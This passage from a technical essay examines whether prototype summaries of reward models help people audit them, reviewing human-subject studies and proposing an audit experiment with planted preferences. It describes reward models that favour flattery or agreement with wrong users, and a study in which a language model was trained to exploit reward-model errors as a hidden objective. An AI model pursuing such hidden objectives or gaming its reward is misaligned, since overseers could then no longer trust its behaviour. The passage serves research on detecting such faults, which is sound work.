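where cⱼ is the number of points per unit of feature j. In terms of the matrix weights described earlier, this keeps the diagonal cells and sets the others to zero. The honest and flattering responses are now 1.84 apart, which gives a similarity of only 0.16. Features with no effect on the reward drop out, so topic no longer matters unless the model rewards it. Responses that are close must still have similar scores, because the squared score difference can't exceed the number of features times this distance.

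How well this works depends on the list of features. If the reward depends on a feature missing from the list, close responses can again have very different scores. The effects cⱼ can also vary between kinds of response. For example, the effect of agreement can depend on correctness.

### Close for the network, unlike for a person

A network can also treat two inputs as similar for reasons that no person would accept. The best-known evidence concerns ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images and explains its decision by showing the matches. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that both deliberately crafted noise and the traces left by ordinary JPEG compression could make these explanations misleading. The network may match a photograph and its compressed copy to prototypes differently,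 even when the two look the same to a person.

These are older results on images, but the difficulty remains. *This Looks Like What?* (2025), a review of research on such models from 2019 to 2024, identifies the quality and number of prototypes as the main concern. The HIVE study found that people's similarity ratings differed from the networks' ratings.

The closest parallel in text is a change of wording, like the synonyms that weakened the Skywork model's preferences in Zang and colleagues' tests. An analyst could test a summary for the same fault by paraphrasing each prototype several times and computing each paraphrase's similarity to the prototype. If unrelated responses are often closer to the prototype than its own paraphrases are, the analyst shouldn't rely on that prototype as an example.

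It is also worth running the opposite test, which changes one fact in the prototype so that a correct answer becomes wrong, then checks whether the similarity drops. A representation that fails this test may still contain information about correctness, but the distance measure gives it too little weight.

### More prototypes than anyone can read

Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and an analyst wants every possible response to lie within 0.25 of some prototype on every feature. Each feature then needs two positions, 0.25 and 0.75, and the prototypes must include every combination. That takes 8 prototypes for three features, 1,024 for ten and 65,536 for sixteen, the number of effective dimensions in Mistral-7B. Even with this coverage, a response can be less similar to its nearest prototype when there are more features. With all weights equal to 1, the lowest possible similarity is 0.83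 for three features, 0.54 for ten and 0.37 for sixteen.

This exponential growth is a worst case. Real responses don't fill the space, and a reward that changes smoothly along a few directions needs far fewer prototypes. Two are enough for a linear head if the score uses differences between distances. The growth becomes an obstacle when the effect of each feature depends on many others, because no small set of examples can then show all the combinations.

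Differences in topic are a more common cause of the same problem. If the difference in topic between a tax question and a poem adds 6 to the squared distance, it multiplies the similarity by 0.0025. A flattering reply about tax then contributes almost nothing to the score of a flattering reply about a poem, so the summary needs a separate flattery prototype for each topic. Covering five behaviours across twenty topics would take 100 prototypes. Subtracting the average representation of the responses to each prompt should remove much of this difference, and so should using features that don't record the topic.

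Prototypes selected from existing responses cannot cover the responses that a language model will produce only after training against the reward. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point per unit along some direction. A summary represents this with one prototype at position 2, which has a value of +2 and a feature weight of 1.

| Position | Reward model | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
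| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.04 |

The summary correctly shows reward rising toward the prototype. Beyond the prototype, it shows reward falling, whereas the reward model's output keeps rising with every further step. An auditor relying on the summary would expect a language model to settle near the prototype, but training would push it past.

Selecting the best of many responses can be enough to produce one far from the average. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of eight responses lies on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 lies 3.9 above it. With a feature weight of 1 per squared standard deviation, a prototype at the first position has a similarity of only 0.003 to a response at the second. Training with PPO could produce responses that are even further away, and in directions the original pool doesn't cover.

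One repair is to add a plain weighted list to the prototypes:

score(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ xⱼ + Σₖ vₖ sₖ(x)

where cⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and sₖ(x) the similarity to prototype k. Far from every prototype the second sum vanishes, and the score continues along the straight line given by the first. In the table above, a coefficient of 1 would match the reward model at every position without any prototype. The prototypes would then be needed only for exceptions, such as a preference for medium-length answers or a reward for agreeing with users who are wrong.

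Extending a straight line to unseen responses is still a guess, because the layers below the reward head can turn a steady change in the text into an abrupt change in the representation. The developer can check it by sampling responses at intervals while the language model trains, scoring them with both the reward model and the summary, and refitting the summary when the scores diverge.

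## Whether prototypes help people audit a reward model

A summary can pass every fidelity test and still be useless to its reader, depending on the reader's task. Suppose a reward model favours replies that agree with the user's mistakes. An auditor might learn to predict which of two replies the model will score higher without realising that the choice is wrong. Another might spot a wrong choice in one pair without realising that agreement caused it, or that the same thing happens on thousands of other prompts. A full audit means finding the unwanted preference without being told what it is.

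Experiments have mostly tested how well people can predict a model's outputs and spot its errors. The main studies of prototypes date from 2020 to 2022 and used text or image classifiers, so they are indirect evidence about current reward models.

### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what a model will do on new cases after seeing an explanation. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some classifiers predicted whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and others predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

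The study's prototype classifier computed similarity as in the scoring formula, with equal feature weights, and gave each input the class of its closest prototype. Participants saw that prototype, the class score and up to six features that contributed most to the match. These explanations were faithful by construction, unlike a summary fitted to a finished reward model.

In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version before and after seeing an explanation of the original. The model was wrong on half the items in the first test, and the edits changed its output half the time in the second, so simple guessing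 rules would not work.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, new inputs | p | Change in accuracy, edited inputs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | −2.6 points | 0.57 | +9.5 points | 0.03 |
| LIME | +5.7 points | 0.20 | +5.3 points | 0.31 |
| Four methods combined | −2.1 points | 0.62 | +7.4 points | 0.12 |

The gain of 9.5 points has a margin of error of 8.6 points, and it is the only one of ten comparisons (five methods on two tests) with a p-value below 0.05. If none of the explanations had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. So the result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

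A plausible reason prototypes helped only with edited inputs is that participants had the prototype in front of them during that test. For new inputs, they had to remember what they had learned, and some reported that this was difficult. An auditor should therefore keep the summary on screen while judging responses.

The individual cases also show that a prototype summary should display which features make a response resemble a prototype, not just the prototype's text. One lukewarm review conceded that a film had a funny moment or two. Its closest prototype was another lukewarm review, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important to the match. The edit kept both words, so a reader could work out that the output would stay the same. For a different review, the explanation marked no words, so the reader couldn't see why the two texts counted as similar.

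Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range is too wide to rule out a connection, but it doesn't support judging a summary by whether auditors say it is helpful.

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *PROTOTEX* on a classifier that detects propaganda in news sentences. The classifier has 20 prototypes, which are learned vectors, not real sentences. For each of the five prototypes that most influenced a decision, participants saw the closest training sentence. The comparison group saw five random training sentences. The classifier was wrong on half of the 20 test sentences, and the researchers told participants to expect this.

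| Response | Prototype examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the classifier's decision correctly | 50% | 43.3% |
| Could not make a prediction | 8% | 23.3% |
| Correct, among those who made a prediction | 54% | 56% |

The last row follows from the other two. The examples made people more willing to answer, but no more accurate when they did. When the classifier was wrong, 43% of responses were correct and 13.3% made no prediction, so the predictions people did make were right only about half the time. The examples gave no detectable help in predicting these cases, which matter most to an auditor.

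### Noticing that the model is wrong

Das and colleagues also asked participants to judge for themselves whether a sentence contained propaganda. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. With prototype examples and the classifier's prediction, accuracy rose to 84% on sentences the classifier got right and fell to 26% on sentences it got wrong. Even without the prediction, the examples reduced accuracy to 38% on the sentences the classifier got wrong.

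Reading five extra sentences may explain part of this fall, because random examples also lowered accuracy, to 44% across all sentences. But the contrast between 84% and 26% shows that people mostly followed the classifier. An auditor who reads examples selected by a faulty reward model could similarly come to share its preferences. Auditors could guard against this by judging the responses before they see the summary or the scores.

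*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports larger experiments on image classifiers, with 950 participants in 19 studies. Two of the classifiers used prototypes. ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarities between parts of images, and ProtoTree makes the same kind of comparison at each branch of a decision tree. The task was to identify bird species, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

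In one set of studies, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species.

| Result | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct predictions | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct species out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% |

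Guessing would give 25% in the last row, which covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. Participants found ProtoTree's explanations almost equally convincing whether the prediction was right or wrong. This was probably not because they misunderstood decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly.

A more likely cause is that people and networks disagreed about which images were similar. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the model's was 0.06. The relationship was not significant for ProtoPNet either. The attacks on image prototypes described earlier can create such mismatches deliberately, but these appeared with ordinary photographs.

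The participants were not bird experts, and the researchers had simplified the displays by leaving out details such as ProtoPNet's similarity scores and the weights that multiply them. A reward summary without its prototype values would lack equally important information. Chatbot auditors also have an advantage over these participants, because they can often recognise a bad reply by reading it. Their main difficulty is finding the right replies to read among many thousands.

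### Finding out what changes the output

The experiment closest to a test of a fitted summary used words rather than prototypes. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) studied a BERT classifier that distinguishes real hotel reviews from fake ones. They fitted a simple model, a weighted list of words, to BERT's outputs on 13,700 further reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them.

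Each participant guessed BERT's output for a review, then edited the review to make BERT less confident without changing the opinion in the review. BERT's output updated as they typed. One group practised with the 20 words that counted most towards each class, along with highlights based on the imitation's weights. Other groups practised with highlights from standard methods that explain one decision at a time, or with no explanation. No group saw explanations for the test reviews.

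| What participants saw during practice | Guessed BERT's output | Reversed BERT's output on test reviews | Average fall in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Highlights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Highlights and lists of words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The word lists more than doubled the share of reviews on which people could reverse BERT's decision. With 173 participants in total and a margin of error of about 8 points on this effect, the evidence is stronger than any of the results for prototypes. The study is sometimes cited as a negative result because none of the explanations clearly helped people guess the output.

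The two findings are compatible because predicting an output requires weighing everything in a review, whereas changing it only requires knowing a few things that push it in one direction. Auditing is more like changing an output, since one reliable way to raise the score with bad text is enough to show that a reward model is faulty. Tests of prediction may therefore underestimate how useful a summary is to an auditor.

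The result supports fitted summaries in general, since a readable imitation gave people practical knowledge of a model they couldn't read. It is weaker support for prototypes, because the successful summary was a plain weighted list. Nobody seems to have repeated the editing task with prototypes.

### Teaching people a reward by examples

Roboticists have studied the related problem of choosing examples of a robot's behaviour to help people understand its reward. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), participants watched a simulated car whose reward was a weighted sum of five features, such as distance from other cars and sharpness of turning. They then had to pick which of four paths the car would take in new traffic scenes.

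The researchers chose examples by modelling how a viewer might infer the weights θ:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × Πᵢ P(exampleᵢ | θ)

where P(θ) is the viewer's belief before watching and each further term is how likely the viewer thinks the car would be to behave that way with weights θ. A perfect reasoner would rule out any weights that would have produced even a slightly different path, and a single example was enough to teach such a reasoner. It was not enough for people. They did better with examples chosen on the assumption that a viewer rules out weights only when the resulting path would look clearly different (p = 0.025).

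That method still did not clearly beat random examples (p = 0.23), for a reason that matters for prototypes. A car that needs to change lanes can speed up and merge ahead of another car, or slow down and merge behind it. On scenes that called for one manoeuvre, people who had seen only the other did worse than people who had seen neither, apparently because they concluded that the car always behaved the way they had seen. When the researchers made sure the examples covered every manoeuvre, their method's advantage over random examples was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, without correcting for the number of tests).

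A prototype summary could mislead people in the same way. In the worked example with three features, more agreement raised the score of a wrong answer but lowered the score of a correct one. An auditor who sees only the flattering wrong answer and its positive value might conclude that the model always rewards agreement. Showing both effects would be better, using a pair of wrong answers and a pair of correct answers, where the answers in each pair differ only in how much they agree with the user.

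In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) built explanations from pairs of courses of action that begin at the same point, each shown with its average reward. The reward function was learned in a small simulated world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They tested the explanations by training a neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 features, to predict the rewards for new pairs. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. The pairs therefore contain usable information, but a person cannot compare 46 features at once, and Wehner and colleagues state that their experiments do not show that the explanations help people.

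### Weights or examples

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed an experiment to test whether people learn a reward better from feature weights or from examples. Sanneman and Shah expected weights to work better when there are few features and each is easy to understand, and examples of behaviour to work better in complex settings. Prototypes add most to fidelity when the list of features is short, but if they are right, that is also when people may prefer to read the weights.

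The plan includes four measures of understanding. Participants describe the reward in their own words, pick the relevant features from a list, predict which of several behaviours the robot would rank highest, and produce the best behaviour they can. The score for a description is the number of statements it shares with the true reward, divided by the number of distinct statements across the two. The statements cover which features matter and, for pairs of features, which one matters more.

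Suppose a reward model values correctness most, then agreement, then length. An auditor then has three features and three pairwise comparisons to identify. One who mentions only correctness and length, in the right order, gets three of the six and scores 0.50. One who names all three features but ranks length above agreement scores 5/7, or 0.71. The measure is sensible for general understanding, but in an audit, the auditor who missed agreement has failed, and a score of 0.50 doesn't show that.

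The measure for the best behaviour also needs a change before it is applied to a reward model. It divides the reward of the participant's attempt by the highest possible reward, so rewards of 4 and 5 give 0.80. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the model's preferences but raises the result to 0.93. Subtracting the average reward of responses to the same prompt from both rewards fixes this.

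### Certifying a reward with a few comparisons

A person could test a reward with a short list of questions instead of trying to understand it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out when such a test can prove that a robot shares a person's values, meaning that every course of action that is best under the robot's reward is also best under the person's. They assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the robot always acts to maximise its own reward.

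If the person prefers A to B, the robot's weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

where Φ(A) is the list of feature totals for A. Geometrically, each such condition cuts the space of possible weights in half with a flat boundary through the origin, and allows only the weights on one side. Several conditions together leave a wedge-shaped region. A test is sufficient if every set of weights inside the region leads to behaviour that the person would also consider best.

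A reward head might have only two weights, w₁ for correctness and w₂ for flattery. An auditor would want it to reward correctness and penalise flattery.

| Auditor prefers | Over | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | Wrong and flattering | w₁ > w₂ |
| Correct and plain | Wrong and plain | w₁ > 0 |
| Correct and plain | Correct and flattering | w₂ < 0 |

The top question is redundant, because any weights that pass the other two also pass it. Those two are enough to certify every pair in which the auditor's preferred response is more correct and less flattering. A head with weights of 2 and 1.2 would pass the top two questions and fail the bottom one, so a test using only the top two would not detect that the head rewards flattery.

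Brown and colleagues removed redundant questions automatically. In a small grid world with three kinds of square, two questions were enough for a proof. In a driving simulator, they tested for approximate agreement, collecting 100 preferences from a simulated person and reducing them to as few as six without losing accuracy on their test set. In a pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

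A language reward model can have a linear head and answer every comparison consistently with its own scores, so it meets some of the assumptions. The serious problem is the assumption of shared features, because no person has a list of weights for 4,096 unlabelled numbers. With six questions, the head's weights could also change by any amount in at least 4,090 independent directions without altering any answer, so the test would miss an unwanted preference along one of those directions. Testing ten named features instead makes the geometry manageable, but the certificate is then valid only if those ten features determine the score.

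The proof also holds only if the person answers reliably. If each of six answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, a reward model that perfectly matches the person's true preferences will pass only 53% of the time. Even when the answers are reliable, a failure shows only that the reward model disagrees with the person on some pair, not which preference is behind the disagreement.

### An experiment with planted preferences

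Studying a full audit requires a model with a known fault, so that researchers can tell whether auditors found it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate it. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. This shows that people can complete a full audit with good tools, but the teams did not audit a reward model or use prototype summaries, and four teams are too few to compare one tool with another.

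No published experiment seems to have asked people to audit a reward model with prototypes. Such an experiment could begin with 16 reward models trained from the same language model. Twelve would learn a planted preference from altered preference pairs, and four would have none. The planted preferences should vary in difficulty. Some should involve a single feature, such as length, and others a combination, such as agreement with users who are wrong. A few should appear only on rare kinds of prompt. The researchers would edit responses to confirm that each of the twelve models had learned its planted preference.

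The analysts who fit the summaries must not know what the researchers planted, or they could choose features that give the answer away. Every auditor would be able to score any response with the reward model, and would work for the same length of time in one of five groups:

| Group | Additional help |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Random examples | Ten random responses with their scores |
| Plain list | Named features with signed coefficients |
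| Prototypes | Ten prototypes with their values, plus feature weights |
| Wrong summary | A prototype summary of a different reward model |

The comparison between prototypes and the plain list matters most, given what word lists achieved in the hotel study. The wrong summary is there to test whether people trust a summary they shouldn't. If people who read it do worse than the control group, an unfaithful summary is more dangerous than having no summary.

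Auditors would name up to three suspected preferences, and graders who don't know which group each auditor was in would check them against the planted one. The limit stops people from succeeding by listing everything they can think of. Each auditor would also write a bad response that exploits the preference they most suspect, and the reward model's score would show whether it works. Audits of the four clean models would give the false alarm rate.

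If 30% of the control group and 50% of the prototype group found the planted preference, the study would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding 30 per group for the clean models gives 600 people in all, which would cost about $14,000 at the rate Arora and colleagues paid. The calculation treats every audit as independent, so the study would need more people if some planted preferences were much harder to find than others. Crowd workers are not professional auditors, so a smaller study with professionals should follow.

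The most practical measure is whether an audit leads to a better reward model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses this kind of measure in a study with a real robot arm. The robot performs a task using its current reward and then requests demonstrations. The study compares people who only watch the robot with people who are also told about a feature that its reward handles poorly, such as a nearby laptop. The researchers retrain the reward on each person's demonstrations and measure the quality of the resulting behaviour. In a similar test of auditing, each person could write ten corrective preference pairs, and the experimenters could retrain the reward model on them and measure how much of the planted preference remains.
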